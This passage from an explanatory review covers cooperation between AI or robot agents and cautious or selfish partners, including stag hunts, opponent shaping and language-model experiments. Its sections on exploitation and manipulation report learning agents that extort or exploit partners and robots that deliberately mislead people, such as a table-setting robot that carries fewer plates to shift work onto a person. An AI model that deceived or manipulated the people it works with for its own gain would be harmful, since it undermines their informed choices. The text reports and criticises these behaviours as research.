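Being able to turn back makes the first move much less risky. Suppose a teammate that gives up waiting loses 1 but can still earn 2 from the small boxes. It then needs only a 25% chance that the partner will follow to make moving first worthwhile. But following is risky again if the partner thinks the teammate might leave before the partner arrives, so the teammate should make clear how long it will wait.

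Going first removes only the partner's doubt about the teammate. If the crate might slip even when both robots lift it, a partner with *t* = 0.2 will still join if the chance of a slip is below about 13%.

### Starting with low stakes

When the teammate cannot go first, it can begin with a smaller version of the task. Suppose a cautious partner judges a new teammate as if they had already met eight times and the teammate had cooperated in six. The partner puts the chance of cooperation at 75%, below the 87% it needs to try for the full crate. If every reward and loss is a tenth as large, it needs only 72%, so it joins. After two successes, its estimate rises to 80%, enough for a half-sized version. After eight in total, it reaches 87.5%, enough for the full crate. Building the same record through lone trips to the full crate would leave the teammate 56 worse off than playing safe.

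This method works only if the partner is less cautious when less is at stake, as the cash experiments described earlier suggest. It also assumes that the partner treats reliability in small tasks as evidence of reliability in large ones.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test with people. A person and a robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in. If the robot succeeded, the team earned 1 for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If it failed, the team lost nothing for a bottle, 4 for the can and 9 for the glass. Stepping in earned 0. A risk-neutral person should therefore let the robot take the glass only if it is at least 75% likely to succeed, but can always let it try a bottle.

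The researchers used data from 222 people to model how successes and failures change trust, and how trust affects a person's decision to step in. A robot that planned with this model moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. A second robot, which ignored trust, started with the glass because it was worth most. Among 201 people who worked with videos of the robot, those with the trust-aware version stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Among 20 people who worked with the real arm, those with the trust-aware version never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The trust-aware teams also earned significantly more in both experiments.

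People's average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, both of which always succeeded. The order of the tasks seems to have mattered more, because people who worked with the trust-aware robot had usually seen it succeed several times before it reached for the glass. The experiment measured doubts about a robot's ability, not its willingness to cooperate, but a person deciding whether to let the robot carry the glass faces a similar choice between a safe outcome and one that depends on a partner.

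### Covering the partner's loss

The teammate can also promise to compensate the partner for being left alone at the crate. A payment of 5 would raise the lone partner's reward from −5 to 0, lowering a neutral partner's threshold from 70% to 40% and the cautious partner's from 87% to 52%. A payment of 7 would guarantee the partner at least 2, so any chance of the teammate coming would make the trip worthwhile.

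A reliable teammate gives up very little by making the promise. If it fails to arrive 5% of the time, it pays an average of 0.35 a round for full cover of 7, while a joint lift earns it 3 more than the small boxes. The promise also gives it a stronger reason to come, because deserting the partner would now leave it with 2 − 7 = −5. A payment above 10 would be too generous, because the partner would earn more from being abandoned than from lifting the crate. The promise works only if the pair can reliably tell who was absent and the partner believes that the teammate will pay.

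### Changing what learners value

Researchers have also tried to make learning agents more willing to take joint risks. In their 2017 paper, Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that giving either agent a larger social weight increases the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. Giving an agent equal weights halves its threshold in this game. If starting beliefs are again evenly spread, the chance that both agents start above their thresholds rises from 9% to about 20% when one agent has equal weights, and to 42% when both do. The chance that both start below falls from 49% to about 25% and 12%, respectively.

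The experiments with pairs used a stag hunt that paid 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, with various losses for hunting alone. Making one agent weight its partner's reward equally with its own helped almost as much as doing so for both. A developer who controls only one agent can therefore improve the outcome for both, and the agent that cares about its partner can end up earning more itself.

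The benefit was smaller in larger groups. With five agents, changing one helped greatly if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but not if everyone played with everyone else. In a task where success depended on the agent who made the least effort, even five caring agents coordinated poorly.

How much one caring agent helped also depended on the game. In a harvest game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait for it to mature, when picking it would give both agents 2 points. A caring agent helped because its waiting made it easy for the other to learn to wait. It helped little in a grid-based stag hunt, where two beginners seldom reached the stag at the same moment. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a caring agent can be exploited in a social dilemma, and does better to be selfish if its partner does not adapt.

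In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues tried a method that leaves both agents selfish. With each action, an agent could also give the other agent 10 points, which were deducted from the giver's reward. Hunting together earned each agent 2 points, and foraging earned 1. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended in joint hunting.

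| Game | Reward for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk | −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk | −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped when agents lost a lot by hunting alone, though about four fifths of the runs still failed. In further tests, larger risks required larger gifts. In the single-round games, giving never benefits the giver, so agents stop giving as they learn, and the games' original equilibria remain.

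Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. But a gift insures an agent against that risk only if it depends on the agent having hunted. In a single round, an agent can receive a gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift does not make hunting more attractive than foraging. More likely, gifts alter the course of learning. As a policy-gradient learner stops giving gifts because they lower its own reward, it can strengthen whichever of its other actions it already uses more, even if that action earns less. In the ten-round game, agents could see each other's last action, so they could use gifts to reward hunting.

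### Steering a team while it works

A more recent method rewards an agent for improving how the whole team works together. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, first train a varied set of simulated teams, giving a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to take a useful next step. A predictor then learns which of these teams the current play resembles. The agent earns a bonus when play moves closer to that of the higher-scoring teams.

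Suppose three practice teams have quality scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the current play resembles them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its score is 0.45. If the probabilities change to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score rises to 0.69 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.24. The agent is not penalized when the score falls, so it could in principle earn repeated bonuses by letting the team's play get worse and then improve.

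Sheng and Paleja tested the method with 30 people in a cooking game. In a kitchen where ingredients had to pass through several steps, pairs of one person and one AI agent scored 251.4 on average, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 for two methods that train agents with varied partners. In another kitchen, teams of two people and one agent scored 479.1, compared with 435.1 and 423.0. Of twelve planned comparisons, only these four showed significant differences. People still trusted the agent less than they trusted their human teammates. The study shows that an agent can steer people towards better coordination, but it doesn't show whether an agent can reassure a cautious person, because nobody in these kitchens could choose a safe solo reward.

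### Making selfishness unprofitable

Reassurance alone will not stop a partner that gains from defecting. The teammate has to make future cooperation depend on the partner's present behaviour. Let *δ* be the weight of the next round relative to the current one, for example the probability that the pair will play again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) to the partner. If the teammate responds to any defection by defecting for good, defecting is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when

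3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*,

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.5. At *δ* = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. At 0.3, they are worth about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat fails. Threats are therefore weak near the end of a partnership or with a partner the teammate is unlikely to meet again.

Permanent withdrawal strongly deters defection, but one mistake ends cooperation forever. Tit-for-tat lets the partner return, which makes an occasional defection more tempting. A partner that defects once and then cooperates earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so *δ* must be at least two thirds to deter it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round instead of 3.

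Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes ignoring a defection. If the teammate forgives with probability *g*, a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 + 3*δg* over the two rounds, compared with 3 + 3*δ* for cooperating in both. The teammate can therefore forgive at most

*g* = 1 − 2/(3*δ*)

of defections without making them profitable. For a partner that values the next round almost as much as the current one, this is about one third. At *δ* = 0.8 it is only one sixth. Forgiveness also makes the teammate easier to exploit. Against a partner that always defects, a teammate that forgives a third of the time earns 0.67 a round instead of 1.

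The same generosity helps when the teammate can't tell whether its partner is cautious or selfish. In the example that opened this section, the pair would have stayed at the crate if the teammate had ignored its partner's one absence.

### Teaching agents to reciprocate

In a game with many steps, an agent first has to work out what counts as cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend conditional cooperators for such games, including designs they proposed in 2017. Such an agent learns a cooperative policy and a selfish policy in advance. It cooperates until its partner's actions or its own falling rewards suggest that the partner has stopped cooperating, then switches to the selfish policy.

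Other methods let the agent discover reciprocity by considering how its partner learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if the partner's policy were fixed. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that an agent with opponent-learning awareness instead optimises its result after the partner's next learning step, accounting for how its own policy affects that step. Methods that influence a partner's learning in this way are called opponent shaping.

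The stag hunt gives a simple illustration. Suppose the teammate cooperates with probability *x*, and the partner is an ordinary learner with a step size of 0.05. If the partner's probability of cooperating after its next update is *q*′, the slope of the teammate's reward is

10*q*′ − 7 + 5*x*.

The last term is the benefit of encouraging the partner. When both agents cooperate 60% of the time, the aware teammate's slope is −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, so it becomes more cooperative. An ordinary learner's slope is −1. The table shows both cases, with the same step size for every agent.

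| Updates | Each of two ordinary learners | Aware teammate | Its ordinary partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The partner grows more doubtful at first, but the teammate's cooperation soon persuades it to cooperate. In the original repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), pairs of ordinary learners defected in every situation, while pairs of learners that accounted for each other's learning mostly learned tit-for-tat. The method needs the partner's payoffs and learning rule, which a teammate rarely knows.

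Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their agent remembers many games in a row, so it can see its partner's behaviour change and learn which of its own actions cause the change. Agents trained only with ordinary learners became extortionate, pushing their partners into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents kept learning while playing each other, they became cooperative, because each put pressure on the other.

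Aware agents learned to cooperate with one another when they trained alongside ordinary learners, while groups of only aware agents kept defecting against one another. The aware agents learned from the ordinary learners that they could influence others, and from one another that extortion doesn't always work. More recently, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training with a varied set of partners can lead to cooperation without built-in assumptions about how those partners learn.

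Language models have similar problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning drove several families of models towards selfish policies in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). The remedy was Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly the model reinforces an action. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two players amounts to

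own advantage + *c* × (own past advantages) × (partner's advantage),

where *c* is a positive constant and older advantages count for less. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and an action costs the agent 1 but gives the partner 3. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the action scores −1 + 3 = 2 and the agent learns to cooperate. If they add up to −2, it scores −4, while an action that gains the agent 1 and costs the partner 3 scores 4. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad. The resulting models cooperated with cooperators and held up even against agents trained to exploit them.

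### When shaping becomes exploitation

The same techniques can also teach an agent to take advantage of a partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. The researchers then gave one model a running count of past outcomes and updated it only after its partner had been updated several times. This model led its partner into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, but improved coordination in the stag hunt.

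In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used trial and error to find DUOS, a learning rule that can exploit its partner using only its own payoffs and what happens in play. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, DUOS and an ordinary learner each began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. These rates imply that DUOS earned about 4.4 a round and its partner about 0.6, though the partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. When two copies of DUOS played each other, however, they reached 99.8% cooperation.

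When the researchers froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the ordinary learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. So the learner was responding to changes in DUOS's behaviour, not just to its final strategy.

DUOS, a rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma, also carried over imperfectly to the stag hunt. It outscored every opponent it met but came fifth overall, because a player can outscore another only by leaving them to hunt the stag alone, which gives up the larger reward for hunting together. When Lee and colleagues trained the rule on the stag hunt, it scored 0.25 more per round.

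### Influence and manipulation

Another objection to encouraging a person to take a risk is that they may have good reasons for caution. A robot that can predict how its actions will change a person's mind can lead them to a choice they would otherwise reject. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) illustrates this danger with a robot and a person setting a table. Both want plates on the table, but each would prefer the other to carry them.

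If the person knows how little effort it takes the robot to carry plates, the robot brings all four, and it gets a reward of 2.4 while the person gets 4. If the person doesn't know this and trusts the robot, the robot can bring just one plate to suggest that carrying is hard, and the person brings two more. The robot then gets 2.8 and the person gets 2, but the table is one plate short.

The researchers also tested misleading behaviour on ten people who helped a robot balance a simulated pole. One version of the robot deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start. People then made more effort, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They also wrongly concluded that keeping the pole upright was not the robot's goal. Agreement that it had this goal fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

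Losey and Sadigh defend such behaviour as a way to avoid giving too much help, for example in rehabilitation, where patients benefit from doing more themselves. In one of their simulations, misleading the person even reduced effort and error for both sides. This defence, that the robot acts for the partner's own goals, is weak on its own because the robot or its designer may be wrong about those goals or confuse them with its own convenience. In the plate example, the robot clearly serves itself.

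A better test is whether the influence would still work if the partner understood it. A robot can openly explain that it is starting with the bottles so that people can judge its grip. Going first and offering insurance also still work when explained, because they reduce the partner's risk. Tit-for-tat works better when the partner knows about it, since a secret threat cannot deter a first defection. DUOS's exploitation would probably fail, because a partner that understood it could defect.

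People who know that a robot may mislead them can still be misled. In Losey and Sadigh's calculations, a fully rational person who already believes that carrying is easy for the robot is not fooled, and the robot brings all four plates. But a rational person who is very unsure about the robot's effort still carries two. The robot therefore has to disclose the relevant fact, here how much effort carrying takes, as well as its general strategy.

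A robot can also mislead people to protect them. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass. If the person seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would step in before it reached the glass. This plan averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The researchers' arm could not speak, but a robot that can should tell the person that it will probably drop the glass. That would give the same warning without staged failures, which might also make the person doubt the robot at tasks it does well.

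Consent can justify some methods that would not work if the robot announced each step. A rehabilitation patient might agree to let the robot sometimes withhold help without saying when, as long as the patient knows the purpose and can end the arrangement. The patient has to agree to this specifically, because agreeing to work with a robot is not enough. Consent also covers only a person's own risks, so a robot that encourages one team member to take a risk needs the agreement of anyone else who would share the loss.

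## How people and language models adjust to bolder or more cautious partners

Any attempt to reassure a cautious partner or restrain a selfish one depends on predicting how that partner will respond. Most of these predictions so far have come from calculations or simulated agents. Laboratory games show what people do in similar situations, and two studies from 2026 tested language models in games of the same kind.

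### How often people take the joint risk

In our stag hunt, playing safe earns 2 whatever the other player does. Five of the games that Dal Bó and colleagues collected from earlier experiments share this feature. Participants in these games could not talk beforehand and did not keep the same partner throughout. The table shows how many cooperated.

| Cooperation threshold | Participants | Round 1 | Round 8 | Range across sessions in round 8 |
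|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% | One session only |
| 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70–100% |
| 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36–69% |
| 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0–100% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0–50% |

The game with a threshold of 0.69 is almost the same as ours. If 73% of partners cooperate, cooperating in our game earns 2.3 on average, slightly more than playing safe. If only 53% cooperate, it earns 0.3. A teammate should therefore cooperate if it joins such a group in the first round, but not if it joins in the eighth.

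Groups differed widely around these averages. At a threshold of 0.75, everyone cooperated by the eighth round in some sessions and nobody did in others. Differences between the experiments may explain part of this, but sessions also diverged within Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment. In one game with a threshold of about 0.43, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. A group's recent behavior is probably a better guide to what it will do next than its payoffs or the average for people in general.

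The chance of meeting again also seems to matter. Among games with a threshold of 0.80, cooperation was higher in experiments where the same two people could expect to play each other more often.

Joint risks are harder to take in larger groups. Suppose the crate needs six robots instead of two, with the same payoffs, and each of the other five comes 80% of the time. If they decide independently, all five come only 33% of the time. To reach the 70% threshold, each would have to come 93% of the time, or 98% in a group of sixteen.

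Economists study this problem with minimum-effort games, where each player chooses an effort level and everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group, so any effort above that is wasted. The experiments began with van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Dal Bó and colleagues summarise the results as a strong tendency to settle quickly on the lowest effort level, even though everyone would earn more at the highest. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that van Huyck and colleagues' participants were uncertain only about each other's choices. Confusion about the payoffs therefore cannot explain the result.

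### Whether a partner's risk attitude matters

Büyükboyacı (2014), in *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game*, studied how information about an opponent's risk attitude affects a player's choice, and found that players' willingness to take the joint risk depended on the opponent's attitude but not on their own. This makes sense if people use a partner's attitude to predict what the partner will do. Describing an AI teammate as cautious could therefore make people less willing to try a joint task with it, even if it is reliable.

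The evidence on whether players' own attitudes to risk affect their choices is mixed. Behaviour hardly changed in Dal Bó and colleagues' sessions that removed the usual reason for caution, which supports Büyükboyacı. But *Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* reports that risk-averse people chose the risky option less often than risk-loving people across a series of games. Responsibility for another player seemed to amplify both tendencies. A single test of risk attitude is noisy, so a study could easily miss a modest effect.

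Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues developed a way to separate caution about a partner from caution about chance. They find the sure payment that a person values as much as playing a stag hunt, then do the same for lotteries with the same possible payoffs and known odds. If someone accepts a smaller sure payment to avoid the stag hunt than to avoid a lottery they consider equally likely to succeed, the difference reflects caution about the partner.

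Players could also tell each other how cautious they are. *Coordination with indirect messages in the stag-hunt game* (Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel, 2017) analyses a game in which a player earns 570 by playing safe, 770 if both players cooperate and 70 by cooperating alone, which gives a threshold of 0.71. One player first sends a message about their attitude to risk, and the other believes it. In the outcome it describes, bold and moderately cautious senders both claim to be bold and then cooperate. Very cautious senders tell the truth, and both players play safe.

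The result depends heavily on assuming that the receiver believes the message. In the model, only about 0.3% of people are very cautious, so nearly every sender claims to be bold. A receiver who understood this would learn almost nothing from the claim. An admission of caution is much more informative, because a sender who wanted the joint reward would have no reason to make it.

### Two people choosing one position

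Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making* describes a task Wenning Deng, Ketika Garg and Dean Mobbs designed that can show how far people will move to accommodate a partner. A stag hunt can't show this because it offers only two actions. In the task, players look for rewards at one of nine positions. Positions further forward are worth more, from 1 point at the first to 81 at the ninth, but a predator is more likely to strike there. Players lose 10 points if they are caught. They know the rewards but have to learn the danger from experience.

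Each person played 120 rounds alone, against two predators of different strength, and then 60 rounds online with a stranger. In each paired round, players predicted their partner's choice and then made their own. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices, and both received the result. *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, an earlier version of the study, reports 250 people in an exploratory sample and 514 in a confirmatory one.

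Some people offset their partner's choice, as in the earlier example of two robots choosing a speed, but compromising was more common. Compromising improved risk-averse people's results and made players more desirable as partners.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans*, repeated the task with 800 agents, all running on the language model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave each agent one of three personas, each a short description of an attitude to risk. They also reanalysed the human data in the same way as the agents' data. In each pair, they labelled the player who had chosen safer positions when playing alone as cautious and the other as bold. The table shows how many positions each player moved towards the other.

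| | Cautious member | Bold member |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Agents | 0.67 | 0.36 |

People started about 1.7 positions apart and closed about half the gap. The agents started 2.3 apart and closed a little over two fifths of it. The bold member moved further toward their partner in human pairs, while the cautious member did in agent pairs.

This reversal may be weaker evidence about accommodation than it seems. If both members of an agent pair had moved 0.51 towards each other while all agents drifted forward by 0.15, that would produce the same 0.67 and 0.36 (after rounding). For people, equal moves of 0.44 and a backward drift of 0.10 would give the figures in the table. Average positions did shift by about these amounts between solo and paired play. The agents may therefore have become slightly bolder overall, and people slightly more cautious, without either group treating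 cautious and bold partners differently.

### Which pairs earned the most

Okada and colleagues call their personas risky, neutral and averse. The next table compares the four pairings they tested, with 100 pairs in each.

| Pairing | Average joint position | Rounds caught | Reward per round for each agent | Reward when each played alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky–risky | 7.07 | 56% | 15.69 | 14.68 and 14.68 |
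| Risky–neutral | 5.98 | 44% | 15.79 | 14.68 and 12.09 |
| Risky–averse | 5.86 | 42% | 15.86 | 14.68 and 7.70 |
| Averse–neutral | 4.30 | 26% | 11.48 | 7.70 and 12.09 |

The three pairings with a risky agent earned practically the same, since the differences between them were much smaller than the variation between pairs. Averse agents had the most to gain from a partner, earning about twice as much with a risky one as they had alone. A neutral agent with an averse partner earned slightly less than it had alone. Replacing one of two risky agents with an averse one did not lower the reward, and the pair was caught much less often.

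These rankings depend on the low penalty for being caught. If the penalty had been 50 points instead of 10 and the agents had behaved the same way, the averse–neutral pairs would have averaged 1.3 points a round, the risky–averse pairs −0.8 and the risky–risky pairs −6.7. The agents would probably have adapted to a higher penalty, but the calculation shows why the experiment is not evidence that bold partners are better in general.

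The persona labels can also be misleading. The "averse" persona described the best choice as "the one with the highest average payoff" and instructed the agent to weigh gains and losses evenly. It did not tell the agent to avoid risk, yet agents with this persona behaved cautiously and earned the least when alone. Two other personas openly favoured safety, but Okada and colleagues dropped them because agents given them never left the first position. A developer who wants a cautious test partner should check how the agent behaves in the task, because the wording of its persona may be a poor guide.

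### Did the agents respond to their partners?

To estimate how much players accommodated each other, Okada and colleagues fitted a model that scores each position as a weighted average of the player's own valuation of it and, with weight *w*, its closeness to the choice the player expects from the partner. Both players always receive the same reward here, so *w* measures deference to the partner's choice, unlike the social weight used earlier, which concerns the partner's reward. A negative *w* means that the player tries to cancel out the partner's choice.

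The average *w* was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people, and it was zero or negative for 42% of agents and 22% of people. This difference partly reflects how far apart the partners started. Members of averse–neutral agent pairs started about as far apart as people did, and their average was 0.39, slightly above the human average. The average was 0.12 in risky–averse pairs and 0.00 in risky–neutral pairs, which started much further apart. People might also accommodate less with partners that different from themselves.

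Okada and colleagues then looked at how players adjusted from one round to the next. People tended to move back 0.37 positions in the next round for each position they were ahead of their partner, while agents moved back 0.08. When a partner had just moved forward one position, people tended to move back 0.15 positions. The corresponding figure for agents was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that people adjusted reciprocally and agents did not.

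The human figures are weaker evidence of reciprocity than they seem, because the analysis can show an effect even when players ignore each other. Suppose each player chooses at random around a favourite position. A player who is unusually far forward in one round will probably be further back in the next, which looks like a move towards the partner. The partner's last move helps to show which player's random variation caused the gap, so it also appears to have an effect. If both players vary equally and independently, the analysis would give 0.67 for the gap and 0.33 for the partner's last move.

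Part of the difference between people and agents may therefore come from the agents' steadier choices. Okada and colleagues suggest that the personas may have made the agents more deterministic. The agents also reacted less to events unrelated to the partner's choice. After being caught, people moved back about 0.36 more than after a success, while agents moved back only 0.04 more. The earlier human study reports that compromise depended on whether the partner returned it, so people may well reciprocate. But a better test would measure the response to concessions the partner makes at random times.

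The experiment shows that agents can reach human-like averages through different behaviour, and that a short prompt can greatly change how much risk an agent takes. Because it used only one model and personas a few sentences long, it does not show how language models in general treat bold or cautious partners. Without personas, Llama's fitted risk attitudes varied only about half as much as people's, so many copies of one model would be a poor stand-in for a human population.

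### Credit and blame

After every paired round, players divided responsibility for the result between themselves and their partner. The table shows the average share they assigned to themselves, as credit for a reward or blame for being caught.

| Player's choice | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than partner's | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
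| Same as partner's | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Riskier than partner's | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

When two people chose different positions, their average claims to credit added up to 113%, while the blame they accepted added up to 92%. Most of this imbalance came from the safer player, who claimed nearly half of the credit but accepted less than a third of the blame. Deng suggests that people who take more risk believe they are earning the reward, while those who take less believe they are keeping the pair safe. Among agents, the riskier player showed the larger bias. The agents chose an even split 74% of the time.

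People with a stronger bias gave less weight to their partner's choice. Garg, quoted by Caltech, says a team's success may depend more on how its members assign responsibility when things go wrong than on how different they are. But the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. It also does not show whether the bias prevents compromise or whether people who compromise less then look for someone to blame. Among agents, the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for the distance between partners.

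An AI teammate may not be able to prevent disputes just by keeping a clear record of who chose what, because people in this experiment saw both choices after every round and were still biased. Agreeing in advance on how to share the blame if a risk goes badly might work better, although the study did not test this.

### Five models and a shared target

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial language models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with a known probability, called the risk, *r*. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 a round.

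The game is similar to a stag hunt with a larger group. Suppose a player thinks that the other five will contribute 100 units with probability *q*, so that its own 20 would complete the target, and that the target is out of reach otherwise. Paying the fair share leaves an average of 20*q* + 20(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), and paying nothing leaves 40(1 − *r*). Paying is worthwhile when

*q* ≥ (1 − *r*)/*r*.

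At a risk of 0.9, a risk-neutral player needs to be only 11% confident in the others to justify paying the fair share. At 0.7 the player needs to be 43% confident, and below 0.5 no amount of confidence is enough. The player should therefore pay nothing at low risk and often pay the fair share at high risk.

In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1. The language models behaved almost the same at both risks. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more than its share.

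A very cautious player might also pay 20 at every positive risk to avoid losing everything, so Huynh and colleagues included games with no risk. In those games, paying is certain to reduce the player's own reward and helps nobody else, so neither caution nor generosity can justify it. Four models still paid, with Grok 4.20, which paid heavily, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna, which paid nothing.

The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but not what each player should try to achieve, so a model could reasonably take reaching the target as its goal. More neutral wording made little difference for most models, but adding a sentence saying that only the player's own final payment mattered had a large effect, as the table shows.

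| Model | Original prompt: no risk | Original prompt: risks of 0.1 and 0.9 combined | Goal stated: no risk | Goal stated: risk of 0.1 | Goal stated: risk of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
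| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the prompt stated the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped paying when there was no risk but still paid in full at a risk of 0.1, which would make sense only for a very cautious player. So the models seem to have paid at zero risk under the original prompt largely because of the goal they assumed when none was given. It is harder to explain in this way why their payments stayed flat across positive risk levels.

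The models' actions also differed from their answers about average payoffs. During the game, Huynh and colleagues separately asked them which gave a higher average payoff, contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly, switching their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions hardly changed. A very cautious player could give the same answers and still contribute without contradiction, because the question was about averages. A developer who relied only on the answers would still have predicted the wrong behaviour at low risk.

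### Fixed partners and the last round

In another 1,000 games, each model played with five partners that followed a fixed rule: always pay 0, always pay 2, always pay 4, or copy the group's previous average. The models played perfectly in 186 of these games, and in all 186 the best strategy happened to be the fair share. No model kept all its units when the partners always paid 0 or always paid 4, even though its payments could not affect the outcome in either case.

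A model that does not know what rule its partners follow has some reason to pay in the early rounds. If the partners pay nothing, the target is clearly out of reach after about six rounds, and no belief about the partners can justify paying after that. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 still paid another 12.1 and 11.1 units on average, while the other three models almost stopped paying. Since the prompt did not show the running total, some late payments in other games may have been arithmetic mistakes.

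The models responded to their partners in simple ways. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained very little. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of the overcontributing Grok 4.20. The study's title, *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, therefore describes the models' response to risk better than their response to partners.

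When everyone in a group paid exactly the fair share, the group had nothing to spare if one player paid less. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid 2 a round, and groups of six copies never missed the target. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of one Qwen3-235B and five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B played alongside another model in 323 failed games, and 92% of these would have succeeded if it had paid 2 wherever it paid nothing in the last round.

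At a risk of 0.9, withholding those last 2 units is a bad choice even for a selfish player, who keeps 22 units instead of 20 but loses them nine times in ten, leaving 2.2 on average. A teammate can protect the group by paying 2 extra units at some point before the end. This lowers its own reward from 20 to 18 if everyone else pays, but prevents a single missed payment from reducing it to an average of 2. The extra payment raises the teammate's own average reward if the chance of one missed payment is above 11%. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, which paid more than the minimum, could make up for a Qwen3-235B partner.

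### People and language models as test partners

Developers would like to test a teammate on language models before testing it on people, because thousands of games with people take a long time. Both studies give reasons to interpret such tests carefully. A group can reach its target every time and still waste most of its resources. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 always succeeded when playing with copies of themselves, but Gemini's average reward was 20 and Grok's was 5. Tests should therefore report rewards as well as success rates, and include unfamiliar partners and games where cooperating is a mistake.

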